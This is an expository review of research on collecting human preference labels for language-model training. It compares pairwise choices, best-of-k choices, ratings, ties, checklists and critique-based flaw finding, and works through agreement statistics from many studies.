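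Asking raters how strongly they prefer an output is another way to get more from each label. In Kagrecha and colleagues' survey of social attitudes, a trained model needed only about half as many people as a simple average when the answers were on finer scales. They explain that to estimate how many people would answer above 3, a simple average uses only whether each rater answered above 3, so answers of 4 and 5 count the same. A trained model can use the exact answers, but yes-or-no answers contain no such detail.

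Khorasani and colleagues used strength to train language models directly. In DPO, the score of an output depends on how much more probable the trained model makes it than the original model did. Ordinary DPO treats a slight preference and a strong one alike. Their method replaces the score gap d between the chosen and rejected replies with

(d − τk) / q

where k is the strength of the preference from 1 to 3, τ sets how much strength matters, and q is a scale for each prompt between 0.5 and 2. The chosen reply now has to win by a larger margin when the preference is stronger. A larger q makes training less sensitive to whether a reply just meets or just misses that margin.

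To learn q, the researchers trained five auxiliary models, each on four-fifths of the prompts, and measured each model's score gaps on the fifth it had not seen. They then trained a small network to predict q from the prompt, with larger values where the gaps tended to fall short of the margin. The best version also divided each reply's score by the reply's length. The table gives win rates against ordinary DPO for Llama 3.1 8B on 800 HelpSteer3 prompts.

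| Method | Win rate against DPO |
|---|---|
| Strength margin only | 54.8% |
| Strength margin and learned scale | 55.8% |
| Strength margin and length adjustment | 56.6% |
| All three | 65.3% |

The learned scale added one point without the length adjustment and almost nine points with it. The size of this effect is uncertain because a reward model judged the replies and each version was trained only once.

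It is also unclear whether q measures disagreement between raters. About 97% of the training prompts had only one pair of replies, and Khorasani and colleagues warn that the scale may reflect a difficult task or other errors in the auxiliary models. A developer could use the method with a single strength label per pair, but could not conclude from a high q that raters disagree about the prompt.

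## Does choosing between two samples raise agreement?

Raters who choose between two outputs agree more often than raters who pick the best of four, but much of the difference arises because agreement by chance is more likely with fewer options. After correcting for this, OpenAI's researchers agreed no better when choosing between two summaries in 2020 than when choosing among four in 2019. Which outputs are compared seems to matter more than how many there are.

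### The 2019 and 2020 studies on one scale

Both studies used summaries of Reddit posts. The table shows chance-corrected agreement, calculated from their raw rates by assuming chance agreement of one in four for the 2019 study and one in two for the 2020 study.

| Between whom | Best of four (2019) | Best of two (2020) |
|---|---|---|
| Two researchers | 0.48 ± 0.07 | 0.46 ± 0.08 |
| Two hired raters | 0.28 ± 0.03 | 0.44 |

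The researchers' scores are almost the same, even though Stiennon and colleagues had the advantage of leaving out indifferent answers.

Hired raters improved, but OpenAI had also changed how it recruited and trained them. The 2019 system needed labels while the model was still training, so the reward model could learn from a careless worker's labels before anyone noticed a problem. In 2020, OpenAI sent out large batches for labelling and trained the model between batches.

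The summaries also differed. The 2019 agreement rates are for summaries from the original GPT-2, and only six of the 30 Reddit summaries the researchers checked were accurate. The 2020 researchers compared summaries from a larger model that had learned from human-written ones. Better summaries might be easier to choose between, because they have fewer flaws to weigh, or harder, because they are more alike. To isolate the effect of the number of options, a study would have to give the same people the same outputs in both formats.

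### What the number of options does by itself

The softmax formula predicts the result of such a study if raters are equally careful in both formats. Suppose one output scores 1 and the other three score 0. In a best-of-four choice, a rater picks the best output with probability 0.475 and each of the others with probability 0.175. Two raters therefore agree with probability 0.475² + 3 × 0.175², or 32%.

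The same four outputs make six pairs. Raters agree 61% of the time on the three pairs that include the best output. On the other three, they choose at random and agree 50% of the time, so the average is 55%. Raw agreement is 23 points higher for pairs than for best-of-four, but the scores corrected for chance are 0.11 for pairs and 0.09 for best-of-four.

With larger differences in quality, either format can come out well ahead:

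| Scores of the four outputs | Best of four: raw | Pairs: raw | Best of four: corrected | Pairs: corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 32% | 55% | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| 3, 0, 0, 0 | 76% | 70% | 0.68 | 0.41 |
| 3, 3, 3, 0 | 32% | 70% | 0.10 | 0.41 |

When one of four outputs is clearly the best, asking raters to pick the best of four produces more agreement than asking them to choose between two, because they never have to compare the three poor outputs with each other. When three outputs are equally good and one is bad, raters all avoid the bad one but split their choices among the three good ones. A capable model that occasionally makes a mistake probably produces this second kind of set more often, in which case choosing between two would produce more agreement.

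### What four options buy, and what they cost

Ziegler and colleagues offered four options per post. A best-of-four choice shows that the winner was preferred to the other three outputs, but not how those three compare. If the outputs are close in quality, the softmax formula implies that one best-of-k choice gives about as much information about their scores as 2(k − 1)/k separate pairwise choices. That is 1.5 pairwise choices for four options, and always less than two for any number of options.

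If a prompt takes P seconds to read and each output takes R seconds, a pair takes P + 2R seconds and a best-of-four choice takes P + 4R. Since a best-of-four choice is worth 1.5 pairs, it saves reading time only if R is less than half of P. This is true for one-sentence summaries of a long post, but not for 300-word replies to a one-line question. Most recent reward models learn only from pairs (Dsouza and Kovatchev, 2025, *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*), and reading time may be one reason.

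A full ranking yields more information from the same reading. By the same calculation, ranking four outputs is worth 3.8 pairwise choices and ranking nine is worth about 12. These figures are lower than the 6 and 36 pairs in those rankings because the order of many pairs follows from the order of others. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (2023) proves that, with enough data, fitting a reward model to whole rankings is more efficient than splitting them into pairs and treating each pair separately.

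Comparing more options at once takes more mental effort, which *Efficient Elicitation of Collective Disagreements* (2026) measures by the number of pairwise comparisons a task requires. Finding the best of four takes three comparisons. Ranking k items takes a number of comparisons that grows roughly as k log k, so developers can ask fewer questions only by making each one harder. The 2023 paper on rankings cites a recommendation that people compare no more than seven options, because of limits on memory and attention.

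InstructGPT's raters ranked up to nine outputs. Their 73% agreement is about 0.45 after correction for chance, almost the same as the 0.44 for OpenAI's hired raters, who compared pairs in 2020. Long rankings clearly don't make good agreement impossible, but this doesn't prove they are harmless, because the tasks were different.

Economists face the same trade-off in choice experiments, which are surveys that ask people to choose between products or policies. According to *The Effects of the Number of Alternatives in Choice Experiment Questions* (Weng, Morrison and colleagues, 2017), adding options makes people more likely to find one that suits them, but it also makes the task harder and may give them more reason to answer strategically. In *How many choice sets and alternatives are optimal?*, Chung, Boyer and Han (2011) allowed the amount of random error in people's choices to vary with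 the number of options and the number of questions.

A best-of-four choice loses its advantage over a single pair if having four options makes raters' perceptions 22% noisier, because the information in a choice falls with the square of the noise. If their perceptions are noisier than that, the choice gives less information than a pair.

#### Picking one summary or ranking several

Gooding, Werner and Cărbune (2023), in *A Pilot Study on Annotation Interfaces for Summary Comparisons*, gave six experienced raters at Google two tasks. The raters first picked the best of five summaries for each of 500 articles, using an interface they had worked with for six months. They then ranked as many of the top summaries as they liked for each of another 500 articles, using a new interface that could highlight every appearance of a word. Three raters judged the summaries of each article.

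Average kappa was 0.59 for picking the best summary and 0.46 for the new ranking task. The researchers suggest that ranking was more demanding and that the raters were not used to the interface. Kappa rose to 0.52 over the last 100 annotations, which supports the second explanation, but the researchers changed the task and the interface together, so the two effects can't be separated.

The best-of-five score of 0.59 is higher than the corrected score for two people choosing between summaries in either OpenAI study. The best-of-five raters had more practice, and their options came from several models and from human writers, so the summaries probably differed more in quality.

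### Choices compared with ratings

Developers can also avoid comparisons altogether and ask raters to score each output. Ziegler and colleagues tried a scale from 1 to 10 before they settled on best-of-four choices. In principle, a score contains more information than a choice, but they ran into three problems:

- Two good raters often used the scale differently, so that one person's 6 might mean the same as another's 8. The researchers had to rescale the scores before combining them.
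- Scores often clustered on a few values, such as 7 and 8. A careless worker could pass the quality checks with a simple strategy, such as always answering 7.
- Raters adjusted their standards as the model changed during training, so the same score meant different things at different times.

Choosing between two outputs avoids the first problem. It also reduces the third, because a rater whose standards rise over time still judges both outputs by the same standards.

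Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, compared the two methods by having the same experts both rate paintings and choose between them. Fifteen specialists in Chinese painting, five for each of three categories, rated 150 paintings from 1 to 5 on five qualities, such as composition and brush technique. After a two-day break, they compared pairs of the same paintings, with ties allowed. The researchers then converted each expert's ratings into choices, so that a painting rated 4 beat one rated 3.

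| Measure of agreement | Choices | Converted ratings |
|---|---|---|
| All five experts gave the same answer | 42.4% | 28.7% |
| At least four of five gave the same answer | 65.6% | 52.7% |
| Fleiss' kappa | 0.373 | 0.306 |

Choices produced a higher kappa than ratings in 12 of the 15 combinations of category and quality. The experts used the rating scale very differently. Their average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and the share of their scores that were 1 or 5 ranged from 10% to 81%.

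Some of the advantage may come from the study's design. The experts all gave ratings first, so they already knew the paintings when they compared them. An expert may also give two paintings a 3 on the five-point scale and still prefer one of them, but the conversion treats the pair as a tie.

The choices took about 108 hours in total, compared with 7 hours for the ratings. Zhao and colleagues also measured how well a smaller panel could reproduce the ranking from all five experts. A ranking from one expert's choices, which took about 7 hours, had a correlation of 0.86 with the full panel's. A ranking from three experts' ratings, which took about 1.4 hours in total, had a correlation of 0.91. This comparison favours ratings somewhat, because three experts are more than half of the full panel. Even so, someone with a fixed budget might do better to collect more ratings.

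#### The same test on chatbot replies

Dsouza and Kovatchev found that choosing between two replies had almost no advantage over rating each one separately. They had 33 computer science students judge 720 pairs of replies from Anthropic's 2022 data, with two students judging each pair. Each student rated the replies singly from 1 to 5 and, at a different time, chose between the two replies in a pair or said they had no preference.

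| Measure of agreement | Choices | Converted ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer | 59% | 54% |
| Same answer, or at least one student had no preference | 81% | 86% |
| Weighted kappa | 0.40 | 0.38 |

Choices show more agreement than ratings if one rater's tie against another's preference counts as a disagreement, and less if it doesn't. In the second row, students favoured opposite replies on 19% of pairs when they chose directly and on 14% when the researchers inferred their preferences from ratings.

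In the painting study, choices had their largest advantage on overall quality, the vaguest criterion. Dsouza and Kovatchev deliberately left "quality" undefined, so if the same pattern held, choices should have helped their students a lot. The two studies differ in material, expertise and size, but together they suggest the gain from choices is modest at best.

The format did change which pairs raters strongly disagreed on. The overlap between the two formats was only 0.25, on a scale where 1 means the same pairs. Students' choices matched their own ratings only 60% of the time. A pair that raters disagree on may therefore be hard to judge in one format but not in the other.

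### Which pairs raters see

In the 2020 study, the researchers agreed with each other about 65% of the time on the hardest comparisons, which were between two varied samples from one model already trained with reinforcement learning. They agreed about 80% of the time on the easiest, which were between a sample from an earlier model and a human-written summary. Corrected for chance, these rates are 0.30 and 0.60, so the same team's agreement doubled on the easier pairs even though it had two options each time.

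Agreement can be nearly perfect when the pairs are very easy. In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026), eight people judged which of two captions fitted an image better. They agreed 95% of the time, and the majority choice matched the reference answer on every pair. The paper attributes this partly to large differences in quality within the pairs.

The opposite can happen with experts. For *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) paid five specialists to rank AI-written research reports in sets of three, which took 45 to 50 minutes per set. The specialists agreed on 55.0% of the resulting pairs, with ties allowed. Several of the six systems that wrote the reports were similar in quality. When the researchers kept only a strong, a middling and a weak system, agreement rose substantially. They conclude that an agreement rate means little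 unless you know which systems people compared.

#### Separability

Ghosh, Srinivasan and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Compare without Despair*, developed a way to predict which prompts will give consistent results when people compare two models. Each model writes five outputs for the same prompt, and a program measures how similar the outputs are. Separability is

max(similarity within A's outputs, similarity within B's outputs) − similarity between A's and B's outputs

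If the similarity is 0.8 within A's outputs, 0.6 within B's and 0.5 between the two models, separability is 0.3. Separability is low when the models write nearly the same thing, or when each model's outputs vary so much that neither has a recognisable style.

As a test of the measure, three crowdworkers each compared five pairs of summaries for each of 200 texts. Each pair contained one summary from each model. When separability was below 0.2, most workers preferred one model in some pairs and the other model in others. When it was around 0.4, fewer than half did.

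On 100 news articles, workers picked the same model in all five pairs only 46% of the time. Random choices without ties would do this 6% of the time, so the workers' choices were far from arbitrary. Workers may also be right to switch models, since a weaker model sometimes writes the better summary. Separability therefore helps predict how much a verdict on two models depends on the sample, but it doesn't directly measure whether two raters will agree.

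#### Comparing replies to different prompts

Another way to widen the gap in quality is to pair replies to different prompts. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) proves that such pairs differ more in score, on average, than pairs of replies to the same prompt. If scores for each prompt follow a symmetrical distribution with one peak, raters should also label these pairs more accurately.

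However, part of the extra difference may come from the prompts. A good answer to an easy question will often beat a decent answer to a hard one, and raters may agree on that while revealing little about which answer to the hard question is better. Higher agreement on these pairs is useful only if the reward model also gets better at comparing replies to the same prompt.

### Why the easiest pairs teach less

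Gooding and Mansoor question whether developers should try to maximise agreement. They contrast a pair of summaries that split 22 raters evenly with one on which everyone agreed, and ask which would be more useful for training. Their experiment favoured a mixture of easy and hard pairs.

In the Bradley-Terry model, the more often raters agree on a pair of outputs, the less each label reveals about the size of the gap between the outputs' scores. If a rater chooses output A with probability p, two raters disagree with probability 2p(1 − p). The Fisher information, which measures how much one label reveals about the score gap, is p(1 − p), half the rate of disagreement.

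Developers also want to learn what raters value. Suppose two outputs differ only in accuracy, and the score gap equals the difference in accuracy multiplied by an unknown weight. Developers learn nothing about the weight from a choice between equally accurate outputs. They also learn little when one output is extremely inaccurate, because everyone will reject it whether accuracy matters a lot or only moderately. The information about the weight is the difference in accuracy squared, times p(1 − p), where p is the probability that a rater chooses the more accurate output. The table assumes that the true weight is 1.

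| Score gap | Agreement between two raters | Information about the gap | Information about the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.25 | 0 |
| 1 | 61% | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 79% | 0.10 | 0.42 |
| 3 | 91% | 0.05 | 0.41 |
| 5 | 99% | 0.01 | 0.17 |

Information about the weight peaks at a gap of 2.4, where two raters agree 85% of the time. Real outputs differ in many ways at once, so 85% is not a target. But the pattern fits the finding that training on the lowest-agreement pairs worked worst, and it explains why perfect agreement isn't ideal either.

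Ghosh and colleagues propose a similar compromise for comparing models. They recommend sampling more high-separability prompts, or sampling from every level of separability, because removing the difficult prompts could bias the results.

### Ties and interface design

A tie option can lower agreement if some raters use it much more readily than others. In the painting study, experts called ties on 0% to 25.7% of comparisons, and those who called more ties agreed less with the group.

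Ties don't always lower agreement. In *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training*, between 41% and 53% of each person's answers were ties, yet agreement was fairly high, perhaps because the protocol gave raters a shared idea of what counted as equal.

Hwang and colleagues' figure of 55.0% is low partly because they count it as a disagreement when one expert calls a tie and the other has a preference. They also report 82.9% under a looser rule that they say gives half credit in these cases, but half credit for all of the remaining 45% would raise the rate to only 77.5%. Full credit would fit the numbers if one expert called a tie and the other had a preference on about 28% of pairs, and the experts chose opposite winners on about 17%. Half credit would then give 69%.

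A developer who collects ties can train on them by adding a third outcome to the Bradley-Terry model. Zhao and colleagues use a version that the statistician Roger Davidson published in 1970:

P(tie) = ν exp((a + b)/2) / (exp(a) + exp(b) + ν exp((a + b)/2))

Here a and b are the outputs' scores, and ν sets how readily raters call ties. If ν is 0.5, the chance of a tie is 20% when the scores are equal, 14% when they are two points apart and 6% when they are four points apart. The developer can therefore use ties as evidence that the scores are close instead of discarding them.

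Some researchers keep only strong preferences. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* tests models only on pairs where the rater called one reply "much better", because slight preferences had proved less stable. These labels are more reliable, but the tests provide little information about how models handle close comparisons.

A single tie option also hides whether both outputs are good or both are bad. In *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* (2026), a study of synthetic speech in Indian languages, raters could choose a voice or answer "both good" or "both bad". These extra options provide some information about absolute quality that ordinary pairwise choices lack.

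Raters in the speech study also gave their overall preference before seeing six detailed questions about the same recordings. The program locked this preference, so they could not change it to fit their detailed answers. Locking protects a rater's first impression but does not necessarily increase agreement between raters.

Before raters chose between summaries, Stiennon and colleagues had them read each one without the original post and write down what they thought it meant. The researchers found that this exposed unclear wording that raters might have missed if they had read the post first.

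In Gooding and colleagues' pilot, all six raters said the highlighting tool was useful, but one never used it. The researchers suspect that some raters praised it because Google employed them, so developers should also check how raters use an interface. The interface also recorded how often raters changed their top choice, which was significantly related to how much they agreed. A developer could use these changes to find difficult comparisons without paying for extra votes.

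### When several answers are acceptable

A forced choice always produces a winner, even if a rater would be happy with every option. Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, removed this constraint in a study of 20 people in Malaysia. They collected 107 prompts on topics such as language, religion and work, with three replies to each from different AI models. For each prompt, three participants marked every reply as acceptable or not. The researchers told them that there was no single correct answer and that they could accept any number of replies.

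Participants accepted more than one reply in 225 of 321 cases (70%). In these cases, having to choose the best of three would have made them reject a reply they found acceptable. The researchers give the example of asking when Malaysia became independent. The Federation of Malaya gained independence in 1957, but Malaysia in its wider form dates from 1963, so people may reasonably accept either answer.

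The main finding is that 85 of the 107 prompts (79%) had at least two replies that a majority of participants accepted. Chua and colleagues call the extra replies "hidden consensus" because a system that keeps only the most popular reply would discard them.

The 79% is weaker evidence of consensus than it seems. Participants accepted 625 of 963 replies, or 65%. If each had accepted replies at random at that rate, a majority would have accepted a given reply 72% of the time, and 80% of prompts would have had at least two replies that a majority accepted. That is almost the same as the observed 79%, so participants may not have agreed at all about which replies were acceptable.

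The result is similar with a stricter threshold. All three participants accepted at least two of the same replies on 23 of the 107 prompts (21.5%), while random acceptance would produce about 20. With so few prompts, a difference of about three could easily be chance.

The researchers checked whether participants were accepting replies indiscriminately. Between 71% and 100% of the replies each person accepted also had majority support, and people who accepted more replies did no worse on this measure. But each person's own vote counted towards the majority. If participants had accepted replies at random, 88% of the replies a person accepted would have had majority support, so this check doesn't establish a consensus either.

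The study is more convincing about individuals. People often find several answers acceptable, and a forced choice between them may record a small or momentary preference. Asking people which answers are acceptable avoids this, but it often leaves a developer without a ranking. On 44 of the 107 prompts, at least two replies tied for the most acceptances, so the developer would have to ask another question to choose between them.

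## Do raters agree more on what is wrong than on which output is better?

Raters often agree more on whether an output has a particular flaw than on which of two outputs is better, as long as someone has pointed the flaw out. They are much less likely to find the same flaw on their own, and they may still disagree about how serious it is.

### The 2019 proposal

Ziegler and colleagues suggested that raters could describe or correct what is wrong with a single summary instead of comparing summaries. A rater who finds no problem has nothing more to do. If there are several problems, the rater can describe any real one without deciding which matters most. They wrote that two people who disagree about the worst problem "may be more likely to agree that the other picked *some* problem". Higher agreement would make careless raters easier to spot.

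They argued this but did not test it. For example, suppose a summary has three flaws, and 40%, 35% and 25% of raters would call each one the worst. Two raters would then name the same flaw 34.5% of the time (0.4² + 0.35² + 0.25²). But if each would accept the other's flaw as real 90% of the time, both would accept 81% of the time (0.9²). These percentages are assumed, but they illustrate how much agreement can rise just from asking whether a flaw is real instead of which flaw is worst.

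Raters can reach a high acceptance rate without checking anything. Two raters who each approve 90% of criticisms at random, without reading them, would both accept 81% of them. They would give the same verdict on 82%, which is the rate expected by chance, so their kappa would be zero. To find out whether raters are checking, a developer has to mix in invented flaws. If half the flaws are invented, and raters accept 90% of the real ones and 20% of the invented ones, two raters agree 75% of the time and kappa is 0.49.

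Free-text comments also have to be matched by meaning before anyone can measure agreement on them. If one rater writes "leaves out the ending" and another writes "incomplete", a third person must decide whether the two comments mean the same thing, and others may dispute that decision too.

### How often people find the same flaw

The closest test of the proposal is OpenAI's *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022), in which contractors criticised summaries that each covered one aspect of a long passage, such as a story's setting. One summary placed a story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique was that it should have mentioned that the kingdom was in a video game.

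For part of the study, contractors wrote deliberately misleading summaries, each with a serious flaw that was hard to detect, and described the flaw. Other contractors then wrote as many critiques of each summary as they could. Some of them worked alone, while others saw eight critiques written by a language model. The writer of the summary checked whether anyone had found the planted flaw and judged whether each critique was valid.

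| | Without model critiques | With model critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Found the planted flaw | 27% ± 5 | 45% ± 5 |
| Share of critiques the writer accepted | 73% | 71% |
| Valid critiques per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Valid and novel critiques per summary | 0.18 | 0.24 |

Contractors working alone found the writer's flaw only 27% of the time, although the researchers had told them to take long enough to cover every possible critique in at least 90% of cases. Yet the writer accepted 73% of the critiques they produced. This matches what Ziegler and colleagues expected, that people accept far more flaws than they find independently.

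Both figures exaggerate the contrast. The writers picked flaws that were hard to spot, so the rate for ordinary flaws would probably be higher than 27%. The 73% includes critiques that repeated the flaw the writer had planted, which the writer would naturally accept. Contractors produced about 0.23 invalid critiques per summary and 0.18 that were both valid and novel. If "novel" means that the writer had not already named the flaw, writers accepted only about 44% of the criticisms that were new to them. That estimate is based on small numbers, but it suggests that 90% may be too high.

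#### Pooling flaws instead of voting on them

When most raters miss a flaw, a majority vote is less likely to catch it than a single rater is. If each of three raters independently has a 27% chance of finding the flaw, at least two will find it only 18% of the time, but at least one will find it 61% of the time. With five raters, at least one will find it 79% of the time. Pooling everyone's descriptions and having other people check each one therefore makes more sense than keeping only the flaws that most raters named. Some flaws are harder to find than others, so extra raters would help less with the most obscure ones than these figures suggest.

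A summary may have flaws even if a rater finds none. Contractors reviewing model-written summaries found something to criticise in 54% of cases when working alone and in 78% when they saw critiques written by a model, though some of the extra criticisms were minor. The average rating was 5.6 out of 7 without the critiques and 4.9 with them.

#### Comparing critiques is as hard as comparing answers

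Saunders and colleagues also had contractors rank critiques by helpfulness. Agreement was about 75%, the same as for comparisons of the summaries themselves. With two options, chance agreement is 50%, so this is about 0.50 after correction for chance.

This result does not contradict the 2019 proposal, which was to ask raters whether a described flaw is real. Someone ranking two critiques has to decide whether a small factual error matters more than a large omission, just as someone comparing summaries does. A developer who collects descriptions of flaws and then asks raters which description is best should not expect agreement to improve.

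Critiques can still help raters choose between answers. In an early experiment, people comparing answers agreed more often with the combined judgement of five unaided people when they were shown human-written critiques, and the improvement was statistically significant. Model-written critiques had a smaller effect, which could have been due to chance.

### Comparing critiques when the bug is known

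McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, studied critiques of computer code, where it is easier to establish whether a flaw is real. They trained CriticGPT, a model from OpenAI's GPT-4 family, to quote parts of a program and explain what is wrong with them. Most of its training data came from a procedure that began with a known bug:

1. A contractor added subtle bugs to code written by ChatGPT and described each one as if they had found it while reviewing someone else's work. The researchers asked them to check that an AI critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts.
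2. The same contractor then compared four critiques of the altered code. Models had written three, and the fourth consisted of the contractor's own bug descriptions.
3. The contractor rated each critique from 1 to 7 on several questions, including whether it identified the known bug, missed any other serious problem, contained a nitpick or described a problem that did not exist. They also rated its overall quality.

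Contractors rated their own descriptions more favourably than independent raters did, so in the final evaluation the researchers made sure that nobody rated their own critique. These raters also saw a description of the bug.

Raters agreed significantly more on whether a critique identified the known bug than on whether it was thorough or contained nitpicks. The researchers attribute this to the question about the bug being more objective. When raters compared the overall quality of two critiques, they often disagreed if the code was an ordinary, poorly rated ChatGPT answer. They agreed significantly more often if the code contained an inserted bug and they had a description of it.

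The description probably helped, because it gave raters something definite to look for. But the inserted bugs were also more severe on average than the bugs people had found in ordinary answers, and raters may find it easy to prefer a critique that catches a severe bug even without a description. Separating these effects would require having raters compare critiques of the same code with and without the description.

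Tie-breaking also lowered the agreement rates. When a rater gave two critiques the same score, the researchers picked a winner at random, so two raters who both considered a pair equal would count as agreeing only half the time.

#### Flaws that a second reviewer misses

McAleese and colleagues also applied CriticGPT to answers in ChatGPT's training data, mostly not code, that one person had rated "flawless". When CriticGPT reported a problem, another contractor reviewed the answer with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the contractor said the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate test without critiques, a second contractor gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers.

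This again suggests that people recognise more flaws when shown them than they find on their own. However, the 24% comes only from answers in which the model had reported a problem, so the two groups of answers may have differed in quality. A confident critique could also lead a reviewer to mark down an acceptable answer.

A description is useful only if it includes the flaw that decides the comparison. In another experiment, contractors had 20 minutes to choose between two solutions to a difficult programming problem, one of which passed all the tests. They could not run the code. Seeing a model's critique of each solution did not significantly improve their choices, because the critiques usually missed the relevant bug.

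### An experiment with checklist questions

With a checklist, every rater answers questions about the same properties, so nobody has to match free-text descriptions. *LMUNIT* (Saad-Falcon, Vivek and colleagues, 2024) tested whether answering such questions first would help people agree on which of two replies was better. The paper calls the questions "natural language unit tests", after the small tests programmers write to check one part of a program.

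Fifteen experienced raters, in three groups, compared replies to 20 user queries. The first group chose the better reply with no guidance. The second assessed each reply against a five-point quality specification before choosing. The third answered checklist questions before choosing. Four experienced raters had written four to eight questions for each query to check whether the replies were accurate and supported by the documents supplied with it.

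The published averages imply that each group had five raters and that their votes split as shown below. The first column shows what five people tossing coins would produce on average.

| | Coin tosses | No guidance | Specification | Checklist questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries with a 5–0 vote | 1.25 | 3 | 7 | 11 |
| Queries with a 4–1 vote | 6.25 | 5 | 6 | 4 |
| Queries with a 3–2 vote | 12.5 | 12 | 7 | 5 |
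| Agreement between two raters | 50% | 54% | 67% | 77% |
| Fleiss' kappa | 0 | 0.04 | 0.32 | 0.52 |

The kappas measure agreement on the final choice of reply, not on the answers to the questions. Saad-Falcon and colleagues also report agreement of 71%, 80% and 86% for the three groups. These figures are the average share of raters who voted with the majority, so they overstate how often two raters agree.

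This small experiment is reasonable evidence that guidance helps, but it does not establish that specific questions help more than a general specification. The checklist group's advantage was 23 percentage points over the unguided group, with a margin of error of about 15, and 10 points over the group with a specification, with a margin of about 16. These margins assume that the 20 queries are independent. The true uncertainty is larger, because five unusually careful or careless people could change a whole group's result.

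The unguided group also agreed unusually little. Its kappa was 0.04, far below the chance-corrected score of 0.44 that OpenAI's hired raters reached on pairs of summaries in 2020. OpenAI's raters had paid training in what the researchers wanted, whereas the unguided group was told only to choose the reply they preferred. The checklist may have had much the same effect as training, because it told people that what mattered was accuracy and support from the documents.

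In 89% of cases, raters in the checklist group chose the reply that satisfied more questions, so the four people who wrote the questions largely decided what counted as a better reply. If any of them also judged the replies, that alone could have raised agreement.

#### When counting answers leads to the same choice

Suppose raters answer six yes-or-no questions about each of two replies, get each answer wrong 10% of the time, and choose the reply with more yes answers, or pick at random if the totals are equal. Two raters will give the same answer to a question 82% of the time.

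If reply A really satisfies five of the questions and reply B satisfies three, the raters will choose the same reply about 85% of the time, because a few wrong answers rarely reverse a lead of two. If both replies satisfy four questions, the raters will choose the same one only 50% of the time, although they agree just as often on the individual questions. A checklist therefore helps most when one reply has clearly fewer flaws, and much less in the close comparisons on which raters disagree most.

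### Agreement on individual properties in 2026

*JudgeProfile* found that raters agreed more on individual properties than on which reply was better overall. Seven people judged 23 pairs of replies. For each pair, they said which reply they preferred and which showed more of each of two or three properties, such as directness. They agreed on 92.3% of the property judgements and 62.1% of the overall choices. After correction for chance agreement between two options, these rates are about 0.85 and 0.24.

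The researchers selected both the 23 pairs and the 55 property comparisons. They chose 21 of the pairs because AI judges disagreed about the winner, so low overall agreement was likely. Many of the properties were also neutral descriptions, such as being more direct, so raters could agree on them without agreeing that either reply had a flaw.

The paper's much larger test with AI judges covered 50,013 pairs and 87 properties. The 21 judges agreed on 88.2% of property comparisons and 74.0% of overall choices. The researchers counted a property comparison only if both judges kept their answers when the order of the replies was reversed, which removed some of the uncertain cases.

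Agreement also varied a lot between properties. When two AI judges preferred different replies, they still agreed 91.5% of the time on which was more harmful. They agreed only 64.2% of the time on which was more factually accurate and 66.0% on which had the more correct final answer. Questions about accuracy have more definite answers than most, but a judge has to know the facts to answer them. A clear, narrow question can therefore still produce disagreement if it is difficult.

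Other results from 2026 show even less benefit from narrow questions. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*, kappa was about the same for a yes-or-no question about completeness as for the overall choice. The students who compared short stories agreed only slightly more on individual qualities than on which story they preferred. Narrow questions seem most useful when raters can check the answer against something specific, such as a source document or a known bug.

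### Where the remaining disagreement goes

#### Severity

Raters who agree on every flaw can still disagree about how much each one matters. In Saunders and colleagues' study, contractors marked critiques as minor, medium, major or critical, with each level meant to be about twice as severe as the one before. A developer could score these levels as 1, 2, 4 and 8 points and prefer the summary with the lower total.

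Suppose summary A has one factual error, while summary B has a medium omission and a minor repetition, for a total penalty of 3. A rater who considers the factual error major gives A a total of 4 and prefers B. Another who considers it medium gives A a total of 2 and prefers A. They found the same flaws but made opposite choices, like the two raters earlier who weighted accuracy and coverage differently.

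People who evaluate translations can also agree that something is wrong but disagree on how serious it is. In Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a widely used system for marking translation errors, raters record the type and severity of each error. One common version counts a major error as five points and a minor error as one. If two raters mark the same words as wrong, but one calls the error major and the other minor, their scores for that error differ by four points.

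A developer can ask raters whether a flaw exists and, separately, how serious it is, so that disagreement about severity doesn't affect the measure of agreement on whether the flaw exists. This shows where raters disagree, but the developer must still decide how to combine the flaws when choosing an output.

#### The choice of questions

Counting yes answers gives every question the same weight, so the mix of questions affects which replies score higher. A checklist with four questions about accuracy and two about coverage, for example, favours accurate replies over complete ones. Raters who use the same checklist may agree closely, even though people might disagree about which questions it should include.

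Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that the weight given to each question matters when a model answers them. Their model chose the preferred reply in RewardBench 91.6% of the time with a single general question, 90.5% with eight equally weighted questions, and 93.5% when they fitted the eight weights to preferences from part of the benchmark. One of the eight questions was whether a reply was thorough and another was whether it was succinct, so even a sensible checklist can contain the trade-off between qualities that it was meant to remove.

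Agreement on many properties does not guarantee the same choice. In *JudgeProfile*, when two AI judges gave clear answers on at least 20 of the same properties and agreed on all of them, they still chose different winners 14.5% of the time. Some other property may have decided these cases, or the judges may have weighed the shared properties differently.

#### Flaws that are a matter of taste

The 2019 proposal works best when raters recognise the same flaws but rank them differently. It helps little when raters want opposite things, as when one finds a reply wordy and another finds it too brief. Such conflicts are not rare, since length was the most common cause of disagreement in *Diverging Preferences*.

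Saunders and colleagues argue that when people have different preferences on a subjective task, there may be no answer that everyone considers free of flaws. The rule that a rater is done when there are no problems would then never apply. They suggest that a good supply of critiques could still help, because each person could pick out the criticisms they care about without having to find them all.

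A fixed list of possible flaws can show more clearly what raters object to. In *Assessing Large Language Models on Climate Information*, Bulian, Schäfer and colleagues (2024) assessed AI answers to 300 questions about climate change on eight qualities, divided into 30 specific issues. Three raters with a relevant education assessed each answer, after completing a tutorial and passing an admission test. They saw an AI critique for each quality. For qualities such as accuracy and completeness, the AI critic also received Wikipedia passages and had to quote them when it objected to something.

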